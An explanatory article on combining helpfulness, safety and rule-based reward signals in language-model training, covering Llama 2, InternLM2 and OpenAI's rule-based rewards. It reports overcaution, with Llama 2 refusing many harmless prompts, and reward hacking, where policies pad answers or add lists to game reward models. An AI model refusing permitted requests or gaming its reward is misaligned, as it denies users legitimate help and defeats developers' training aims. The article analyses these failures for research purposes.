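# Combining separate helpfulness, safety and rule-based rewards in one training run

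## The 2016 proposal to combine several rewards, and the two ways of reading it

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a program scores the action with a number called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning in the later stages of building language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, after the model has learned to predict text and reply to instructions. Researchers call the language model in this setting the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing responses. A reward signal is any number that developers compute from a prompt and a response and use to train the policy.

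Many training runs use several reward signals at once, such as a score for helpfulness, a score for safety and perhaps some points for obeying a written rule. The training procedure needs one number per response, so a function called the combining rule merges the signals. Using several signals is appealing partly because it offers protection against reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designers did not intend.

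An early statement of that hope appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of ways in which machine learning systems could cause accidents. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which may close its eyes if designers reward it for seeing no mess, or make new messes if they reward it for cleaning up. The paper lists ten preliminary defences against such behaviour. One of them, "Multiple Rewards", is four sentences long and reports no experiment. It proposes that a combination of rewards "may be more difficult to hack and more robust". The rewards could be different physical implementations of one mathematical function, or "different proxies for the same informal objective". Designers could combine them by taking the average, the minimum, quantiles "or something else entirely". The proposal ends with a warning that some bad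 behaviours may affect all the reward functions in a correlated way.

In a hypothetical example, three cameras rate the cleanliness of a dirty room out of 10, and a robot has hung a picture of a clean floor in front of one of them. The ratings are 9, 2 and 3. The average is 4.7, the median (a quantile) is 3 and the minimum is 2, so the robot gets the least reward from the trick when the minimum is used. But if the robot switches off the lights and every camera gives a rating of 9, all three ways of combining the ratings also give 9.

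### How a language model learns from a reward

The robot's designers could at least try to write down what a clean floor is. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by learning the reward from comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual recipe. The developers take a prompt, have a language model write two responses, and ask a person which is better. They then train a reward model, typically a second language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number, to give the chosen response the higher score. For one comparison the quantity to minimise, the pairwise loss, is

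$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer $y_c$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to lower its average loss over tens of thousands of comparisons.

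The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and the scores have no natural zero. This is harmless with a single reward model but causes problems when several are combined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that each reward model can settle on a different constant for each prompt, which makes a minimum or median across models meaningless. To fix this, they added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

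Once the reward model exists, the developers turn to the policy. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) changes the policy's parameters slightly so that responses with high scores become more probable. The cycle then repeats, often for thousands of steps. To keep the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as, developers usually subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

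$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the probability of the response under the current policy, $\pi$, with its probability under the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A response that has become ten times as likely loses $2.3\beta$ points, or 0.23 points when the weight $\beta$ is 0.1. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from the starting model to raise its score.

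Training against a reward model needs some restraint because the reward model is only a proxy. Suppose that longer answers were usually better in the comparisons. The reward model may then learn to score length itself. This does no harm at first, since answers that grow from one line to a paragraph often do improve. But the policy keeps lengthening them, and soon its answers are longer than any in the comparisons. At that point, extra length still raises the score but no longer helps the reader. Training past the point at which a higher score still means better behaviour is called overoptimization. The example comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which also reports that policies had produced very long answers in practice, even when a short one would have been preferable.

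Their own experiments put numbers on the effect. Human judgements are expensive, so they appointed a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and on these they trained much smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

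$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{o}} \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ captures the early gain and $\beta_{\text{o}}$ the damage that builds up with distance (it has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty). Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta_{\text{o}}$, so the damage built up more slowly. The KL penalty turned out to be a weaker safeguard than its popularity suggests. In this set-up it had much the same effect as stopping the training early: at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

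### Several estimates of one thing, or several things

If one reward model is exploitable, the 2016 item offers an obvious next step, which is to train more of them. In the narrow reading of "Multiple Rewards", every signal estimates the same quantity. Five reward models learn from the same human comparisons, and each score is the true quality of the response plus that model's own error. Machine learning researchers call such a group an ensemble. Averaging helps to the extent that the errors differ, and the arithmetic is simple. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the variance of the averaged error for $J$ models as

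$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of a single model and $\rho$ the average correlation between the errors of two models. Five models with unrelated errors cut the variance to a fifth. If the correlation is 0.5, they cut it only to three fifths, and no number of further models brings it below half. This is the closing warning of the 2016 item in algebraic form.

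Experiments have supported both the hope and the warning: ensembles reduce overoptimization, but their members share too many errors to end it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reused the gold-model design with ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among annotators. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 sampled responses, two combining rules removed overoptimization: taking the minimum, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Under reinforcement learning, the same rules only reduced it, and preventing it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which markedly reduced performance. Eisenstein and colleagues, working with human comparisons,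 got less encouraging results. Their ensembles beat single reward models, most clearly when the members came from separate pretraining runs, but policies trained against those ensembles still found hacks that worked on every member. About half of an assistant's answers came to contain lists, against roughly 8% of the responses in the human data, and summaries doubled in length. Later results have also been modest. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected fresh comparisons and retrained over four rounds. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds brought no significant gain over using the latest one, and some overoptimization remained. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among as many as 32 answers to school mathematics problems, and the full panel raised the share of correct choices by about 3 percentage points over a single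 judge. They also proved that an error shared by all the judges cannot be detected from their scores alone.

The broader reading drops the assumption that the signals estimate the same thing. One reward model scores helpfulness and another scores safety, as in Meta's Llama 2, or a program checks the response against explicit criteria and returns a rule-based reward. Such signals can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, a polite refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent deserves a low score for helpfulness and a high one for safety. In an ensemble, a gap that large is a reason to suspect error, which is why Coste and colleagues penalize disagreement. Applied to helpfulness and safety, the same penalty would count against the refusal the developers wanted.

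Averaging an ensemble also gives a best guess at one number, whereas averaging helpfulness and safety rewards sets how many points of one make up for a lost point of the other, and somebody has to choose that ratio.

This broader reading stretches the original text, which refers to a single informal objective. Helpfulness and safety look more like parts of an objective than rival measurements of it. A defender could call them two proxies for one informal objective, "being a good assistant", but this is not very convincing. A proxy for the whole objective should track it at least roughly, and a policy that refuses every request can earn an excellent safety score while being useless. Other passages in the 2016 paper are closer to present practice. In discussing adversarial reward functions, Amodei and colleagues mention systems with several pieces, trained on different objectives, that check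 each other. In discussing side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to, they suggest that a designer really wants the task done subject to common-sense constraints. Adding a safety reward to a helpfulness reward is a natural extension of that idea. But their claim that a combination is harder to hack appears under "Multiple Rewards" and concerns signals with a common target.

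It is far from obvious that the claim still holds when the target changes. If one reward model overvalues length, four more trained on the same comparisons will probably overvalue it too. A safety score might not, but it wouldn't be expected to fall when an answer is padded with harmless text, so it doesn't protect against this hack. A rule that deducts points from answers over 300 words would protect against it. An added signal helps only if the hack lowers it, and experiments are needed to show whether different kinds of signals make different mistakes in practice.

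Combining reward signals can teach a policy the wrong behaviour even when each signal is accurate. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. Complying scores 6 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, while refusing scores 1 and 2. Both reward models have scored both responses correctly, but the sum is 4 for complying and 3 for refusing, so training on the sum teaches the policy to comply. This is an aggregation failure, a loss of intended behaviour caused by how the signals are combined. An ensemble of perfectly accurate members could not fail this way, because all of them would return the same score and the average would equal it.

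The case for combining unlike rewards therefore depends on whether a policy that games one signal must still satisfy all the others, which the 2016 proposal did not have to settle. If it must, each added reward rules out some of the available hacks. But the policy may instead be able to exploit the combining rule, making up for a low score on one signal with a high score on another.

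## Llama 2: two reward models and a rule for choosing between them

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download. Meta trained the chat versions with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and used a fixed rule to choose which score counted for each response. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule with its numbers, so a reader can work out by hand what reward a given response would have received. Meta had moved to a different design by 2024.

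### Why Meta split the reward

A response can be helpful but unsafe, such as instructions for making a bomb. Touvron and colleagues expected such conflicts to be difficult for a single reward model, which would have to both identify the better response and detect adversarial prompts (those written to provoke harmful behaviour). Separating helpfulness from safety also let Meta give annotators specific guidelines for each. For helpfulness, annotators judged how well a response fulfilled the request. For safety, they wrote prompts they thought would provoke unsafe behaviour, then chose the safest response.

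For both helpfulness and safety, an annotator compared two responses from different versions of the model and rated the preference on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The safety comparisons also had labels for whether each response was safe. In 18% of them the chosen response was safe and the other unsafe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out every comparison in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, reasoning that people would prefer the safer response anyway.

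Both reward models trained on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. About half of the helpfulness model's data came from Meta's helpfulness comparisons, and the rest came from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model trained on 90% safety data (Meta's own plus a public set from the AI company Anthropic) and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. The table gives each model's accuracy, meaning how often it gave the higher score to the response the annotator had chosen. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

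| | Safety test set | Helpfulness test set |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reward model | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness reward model | 62.8% | 63.2% |

The helpfulness model led by 7 points on helpfulness, but the safety model led by only 1.7 points on safety, which seems a small gain from training a second model. The gap is probably small partly because the helpfulness model was also trained on safety comparisons. The average also includes many pairs that annotators could barely tell apart. Where they rated the chosen response significantly better, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%, so the safety model made a little over half as many errors. Touvron and colleagues reported no accuracy for a single model built to do both jobs, but given the helpfulness model's 62.8% average on safety, such a model might have come close to matching the two specialists.

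The pairwise loss depends only on the differences between scores, so Meta added a term to the safety model's loss that trained it to classify each response as safe or unsafe. With this term, 90.4% of the unsafe responses in the test set scored below 0.5, compared with 73.0% without it.

### The combining rule

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might elicit unsafe responses, and the combining rule then selected one of the two scores:

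$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a risk tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ is the helpfulness score. The rule uses the safety score if the prompt is tagged or if the safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise it uses the helpfulness score.

If a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.14, its reward is 0.14. If the safety score rises to 0.16, the reward jumps to 0.9. Further improvement in safety, even to 0.99, adds nothing, so training pushes the policy hard towards the threshold but not beyond it.

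On a tagged prompt, a refusal with a safety score of 0.95 gets a reward of 0.95 whether its helpfulness score is 0.2 or 0.8, so a curt refusal and a useful one get the same reward if the safety model scores them equally. Helpfulness can still have an indirect influence, for instance through the helpfulness data used to train the safety model or through behavior the policy learned on other prompts.

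The rule does not trade helpfulness against safety as a sum would, but its result depends heavily on the tag. Touvron and colleagues printed both scores for several individual responses, and the last two columns below apply the rule to some of them.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward without a tag | Reward with a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how a Ponzi scheme works | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
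| Refuses to help a car dealer cheat customers | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Supplies an insult about someone's mother for a comedy roast | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Supplies an insult about wrinkles for the same roast | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Refuses to write jokes for the roast | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Warns against sexual activity with a pan | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

The last response is a warning, but the user had asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. Another version of the model treated it as food, though it wrongly described a spicy Thai dish, and scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. Without a tag, the rule uses the helpfulness scores, so the food answer earns more than the warning, 0.18 to 0.07. With a tag, it uses the safety scores, and the warning earns more, 0.92 to 0.53. Ignoring the warning's correctly low helpfulness score would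 be an aggregation failure, but the published examples don't show which prompts had tags.

The rule can also lower a response's reward when its safety score rises. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.07 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but only 0.07 if its safety score is 0.16. This may have mattered little in practice, since it affects only responses that score low on both helpfulness and safety.

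On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it (recall). On an untagged prompt, each of the other 45% would have received its full helpfulness score. A higher threshold would have caught more of them, but presumably would also have penalized more safe answers.

The share of unsafe responses that slipped through in training depends on how many risky prompts Meta failed to tag, a figure it did not publish. The 45% missed on the test set does not measure this, because the test prompts came from annotators who were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Many such prompts would have had a tag in training, so the threshold would not have mattered for them.

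Meta then applied two transformations to the selected score and subtracted the KL penalty:

$$R(x,y) = \text{whiten}\big(\text{logit}(R_c(x,y))\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The logit function, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, reverses the step that squeezed the scores into the range from 0 to 1. Whitening normally means rescaling the results to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. These steps were meant to make training stable and keep the reward in proportion to the penalty. The penalty's weight, $\beta$, was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

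The logit also changes how much a given improvement in the safety score adds to the reward. On a tagged prompt, raising the score from 0.50 to 0.54 adds 0.16 before whitening, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65, about ten times as much. A response that is already very safe can therefore still gain a lot from extra caution, and no helpfulness score offsets that gain.

All this applied to PPO, which Meta used only late in the process. Meta trained earlier versions of the chat model by rejection sampling, which meant generating several responses to each prompt with the 70-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuning on the one a reward model scored highest. The rule was therefore one of several influences on the finished models.

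### Safe models that refused too much

Touvron and colleagues checked for overoptimization. Three annotators rated each response in a set on a seven-point scale, and both reward models' average scores rose with the human ratings. The team also compared its reward models with a more general one, trained on public datasets, and saw no divergence. They suggested that regular retraining on fresh comparisons had helped. These results are decent evidence against gross reward hacking. However, Meta's own reward models had also trained on public datasets, so the general model may have shared some of their errors. Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT was also smaller when GPT-4 was the judge than when Meta's reward models were. Touvron and colleagues attributed the gap to bias in the reward models, but it could also be a sign of mild overoptimization.

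The models were cautious. On about 2,000 adversarial prompts, human raters found that they violated content standards as often as ChatGPT and several open models, or less often, though Meta wrote the standards and acknowledged that they probably favoured its own models. The largest model's rate of toxic output on the ToxiGen test fell from 24.6% before chat training to 0.01% afterwards.

Meta also measured false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request for irrelevant safety reasons. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and mixed in growing portions from a set of about 100,000 safety examples. The average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level. False refusals remained very rare on ordinary prompts, rising from 0.006% (one case) to 0.05% (eight cases). But on 210 borderline prompts, which sounded dangerous but were harmless, the rate rose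 from 15% to 27%. The model refused requests for a "bomb drink" for a party and a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, for example. The average helpfulness score did not reflect this increase, presumably because few ordinary prompts sound dangerous. Touvron and colleagues conceded that their safety tuning sometimes "goes too far".

Outside researchers found the same problem on a larger scale. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, but it fully complied with none of the unsafe ones. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that used violent words in a safe context, including one about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. Mistral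 7B, a smaller open model with little safety training, refused almost no safe prompts and complied with most of the unsafe ones. GPT-4 had the best balance. It fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and complied with only one unsafe prompt, so a model can evidently refuse nearly all dangerous requests without refusing a third of the harmless ones.

Many of the refusals came from the system prompt, a set of instructions that Meta placed before every conversation, including one to avoid harmful content. Without it, full refusals fell from 38% to 14% and partial refusals from 21.6% to 15.6%. Meta withdrew the system prompt after this and other criticism. Röttger and colleagues suspected that the remaining refusals came from lexical overfitting. If words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe prompts during safety training, the model may have learned to refuse any prompt containing them.

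It is hard to tell how much of this excess caution the combining rule caused. The rule is a plausible cause because it rewards safe refusals on tagged prompts regardless of their helpfulness score. But Meta published no run with a different rule, and the training had other sources of excess caution. One was context distillation, in which Meta had the model write answers under a safety instruction, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the instruction removed. Meta found that this could also produce false refusals, and restricted it to adversarial prompts where the safety reward model preferred the new answer.

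Later experiments also produced over-refusal without a combined reward. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. With 50,000 safety examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model refused up to 35% of prompts on one over-refusal test and 70% on a harder one. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed stable even with the largest training sets, so over-refusal also depends on the base model.

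*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the wording of safety examples greatly affected how often a model complied with safe prompts. A Llama model trained on bare refusal statements complied with 48% of XSTest's safe prompts after 256 examples, but only 16% after 2,048. When the same model was trained on responses that gave only the reasons for concern, its compliance stayed above 70% with up to 1,024 examples, and it still complied with no more than 6% of harmful requests. A better rule for combining the rewards might have reduced Llama 2's over-refusal, but it would probably not have eliminated it if the safety data taught the policy to refuse whenever a particular word appeared.

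### What replaced the two-model design

For Llama 3, Meta dropped the separate safety and helpfulness reward models and the rule for choosing between their scores. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one reward model "covering different capabilities", trained on all of Meta's preference data. Meta used it to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 responses per prompt for fine-tuning (rejection sampling), then trained the policy further with DPO. Meta also tried PPO, but DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

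In Llama 3, the conflict between helpfulness and safety remained, and Meta managed it through the training data. Alongside adversarial prompts, it collected borderline prompts with helpful answers, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. It tested different proportions of adversarial, borderline and ordinary examples to find the best mixture, judging each by the resulting rates of both violations and false refusals. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach comparable safety. Meta also released a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, which developers could use to check prompts and responses for violations. On Meta's internal tests, the largest Llama 3 model without this classifier produced significantly fewer violations than a competing open model, but it also refused more harmless prompts. No experiment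 in the paper isolates the effect of going from two reward models to one.

Llama 3's developers still combined different kinds of signals when they selected training data. An earlier Llama model graded coding answers for correctness and style, and Meta at first kept only those with full marks on both. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because this filter removed a disproportionate number of hard problems, so Meta revised some of the answers to the hardest problems until they passed. For general quality, Meta kept an example if either the reward model or a prompted Llama model rated it highly, since the two often disagreed.

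*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) still trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, the first built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the second on the 8-billion-parameter version.

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of Chinese and English language models, explicitly contrasts its single conditional reward model with Llama 2's pair. The main objection to separate models was that each additional one would further slow PPO, which already required four networks of the same size: the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and a critic that estimates future reward. So the InternLM2 team trained one network on up to 2.4 million preference pairs from dialogue, coding, mathematics and other fields, with a different system prompt for each kind of preference. During PPO, they placed the appropriate prompt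 before each exchange in the reward model's input only, so the same network could score one response for harmlessness and another for mathematical accuracy. An extra term in the loss kept scores between −5 and 5, so the team did not have to readjust PPO each time it retrained the reward model.

This removes the second network, but a person or program still has to choose the system prompt for each query, a choice much like the one behind Llama 2's tag. If a harmless question about a dessert gets the harmlessness prompt, the reward model will presumably judge the answer for harmlessness. The design also has no safety threshold to catch dangerous answers to queries that looked ordinary.

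The InternLM2 team did not expect the conditional design to stop reward hacking, and it addressed hacking separately. After each of three rounds of training, the team looked for hacks in the policy's responses and built preference pairs that contrasted responses from early and late in the round. Adding 20 to 100 such pairs to the reward model's training data was enough to largely suppress a given hack. In a slower process, human annotators compared responses from several stages of training to improve the reward model overall.

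Reinforcement learning raised the 20-billion-parameter chat model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo judges the responses, from 8.0% to 21.8%. But the model's accuracy on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses obey explicit instructions such as a word limit, fell from 48.7% to 42.2%.

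## Rule-based rewards added to a helpfulness score

Meta trained its safety reward model on comparisons between responses, so changing its guidelines would have required new comparisons and retraining. A rule-based reward is easier to change because developers can rewrite the criteria. In the best-documented case, OpenAI had a language model check responses against written criteria, then added the resulting points to the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

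DeepMind had already done part of this with Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot that could look up answers with Google Search. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 rules for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Human raters took one rule at a time, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether it did. DeepMind used these records to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that a conversation broke a given rule. It trained a separate preference model on people's choices between replies. The reward was the sum of the preference score and the average rule score, both rescaled because their ranges differed, plus programmed rewards for valid and concise replies. Because the rule scores were averaged, a reply that broke one rule and kept the other 22 lost only a twenty-third of the rule reward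 before rescaling.

Training on the preference score alone made the replies more popular with raters, but the chatbot also broke more rules. Adding the rule scores reduced the violations, and adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts reduced them further. Raters who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

Instead of training a rule model, OpenAI had GPT-4 grade responses using a multiple-choice rubric, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A grader could sort each response into one of four classes: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a poor style (such as evasive or rambling), disallowed content, or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded refusals on harmful prompts and answers on prompts known to be safe. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but the graders were only one of several changes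 that contributed to the drop.

### How OpenAI turned written rules into a reward

A year later, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) described the full method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. It starts from two documents, which they call policies in the everyday sense. The content policy defines which requests are unsafe. They used a simplified example covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy sets the right type of response for each category of request. A request for criminal advice gets a hard refusal, meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who talks of self-harm gets a soft refusal, which acknowledges the user's emotional state and gently encourages them to seek help. Other requests get an answer, including borderline ones such as classifying a hateful sentence.

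The next step is to break the behaviour policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology, judgmental language or unsafe content. Mu and colleagues had observed that language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they rate a response against a whole policy. A language model grades each proposition, and the reward uses the probability it gives to "yes", so a doubtful case might count as 0.6. The main experiments used a grader with no safety training because it labelled disallowed content more precisely.

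Rules then sort responses into five tiers. For a hard refusal, the top tier requires an apology and a statement of inability, with nothing added. The second tier allows flaws of style, such as a reference to safety guidelines. The third is for responses that behave wrongly but aren't dangerous, such as a judgmental refusal, the fourth for responses that make no sense, and the fifth for responses with disallowed content. Each tier's probability is the product of the relevant proposition probabilities, rescaled so that the five tiers add up to one. These five probabilities and the proposition probabilities are used together as features, for a total of 18 to 23 depending on the type of response.

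The total reward is the helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of the features:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_h(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_h$ is the score from the helpful-only reward model, $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ its weight. To choose the weights, the team needed responses in a known order of quality, and it had a language model write them. For each of about 6,700 safety-related prompts, the model produced four responses. If the prompt called for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the disallowed content. Since the team had requested each flaw on purpose, nobody had to rank the results by hand. The fitting procedure then minimizes a hinge loss:

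$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

$D$ is the set of pairs in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$. A pair adds nothing to the loss if $y_a$ scores at least one point higher than $y_b$. Otherwise, it adds the amount by which the lead falls short of one point. The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in a helpfulness score does not affect the fit. With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

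Suppose a user asks for working malware. The table uses invented scores and only three features, weighted +1 for refusing with an apology, −2 for judgmental language and −3 for disallowed content.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed | Rule points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
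| Working malware | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.9 | −0.9 |

The helpfulness score alone ranks the three responses in exactly the wrong order. If all the weights were zero, the three pairs would have losses of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. With the weights above, neighbouring responses are 1.1 and 1.0 points apart, so the loss is zero and larger weights would not reduce it. In the real experiment, by contrast, the helpfulness model gave the three kinds of response similar scores, as expected, since its training comparisons included no unsafe requests. Adding the rule points separated them in the right order.

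The method still depends on sorting the prompts first, as Llama 2's did. An automatic labeller decided which type of response each training prompt called for, and therefore which features applied. Human labels agreed on 85% of the prompts it marked as deserving an answer. For many of the other 15%, the rules presumably rewarded the policy for answering a request that the annotators would have refused.

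### Safer than helpfulness training, less cautious than human data

Mu and colleagues compared three models of a size comparable to GPT-4, all trained with PPO. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from human safety data, in which experienced annotators rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The third was fine-tuned on the ideal synthetic responses and then trained with the rule-based reward. The rule-based reward required human labels for only 518 responses, which the researchers used to adjust the grader's instructions. By comparison, Sparrow's developers had collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations.

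In the main human evaluation, researchers on the team labelled responses without knowing which model had written them. They judged that 283 of the prompts should be answered and 70 should get a hard refusal. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is high only if both are high.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe prompts not refused | F1 |
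|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based reward clearly beat the human safety data on over-refusal, though not on safety. Its 1.3-point lead in F1 score over helpfulness training is much less certain, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The F1 score also treats a dangerous answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, which few developers would. Better evidence for the rules comes from 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's safety classifier, rated 85.7% of the helpful-only model's responses safe, compared with 95.2% of the rule-trained model's. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

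The human-data model might have done better with better data. Its first version refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set. Only a third of the safe prompts in its training data included an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, and the policy learned to refuse. The team then added refusals to the data as bad examples. The model in the table was trained on this corrected data and was still overcautious.

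When Mu and colleagues added the rule points to the reward model trained on human safety data, over-refusals fell by 16 percentage points in a smaller policy. In this case the combination resisted a known hack, because needless refusals lost points under the rules even though the learned reward model scored them well.

Further experiments with the smaller policy test the parts of the method separately. All the figures below come from the automatic evaluation. The paper's appendix evidently reverses the two column headings for these rows, because the figures as labelled contradict the paper's text. The table below corrects the order.

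| Training of the smaller policy | Without unsafe content | Safe prompts not refused | Ideal style of hard refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning on ideal responses, no rule points | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Full method | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| No helpfulness score on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
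| Hand-set weights times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

Fine-tuning accounts for a little under half of the gain in safety, and the rule points account for the rest. Removing the helpfulness score from the safety prompts had surprisingly little effect. Safety stayed the same, and the policy refused 2.4 percentage points more of the safe prompts, not much larger than the measurement error. The rules already gave points for a complete answer when answering was appropriate, so they could train a usable policy on those prompts almost without the helpfulness score. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that each signal corrects the other's errors.

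The hand-set weights were 1 for the ideal tier, 1/3 for acceptable responses with flaws of style, −1/3 for both undesired and illogical responses, and −1 for disallowed content. They made the policy safer than the fitted weights did but also made it refuse more often, and multiplying them by ten increased both effects. Even with the larger weights, the policy refused far fewer safe prompts than the human-data model of the same size, which refused about a quarter of them. The fitted weights are one point on a trade-off between safety and refusals, and a developer who worried more about dangerous answers could reasonably have chosen the larger hand-set weights.

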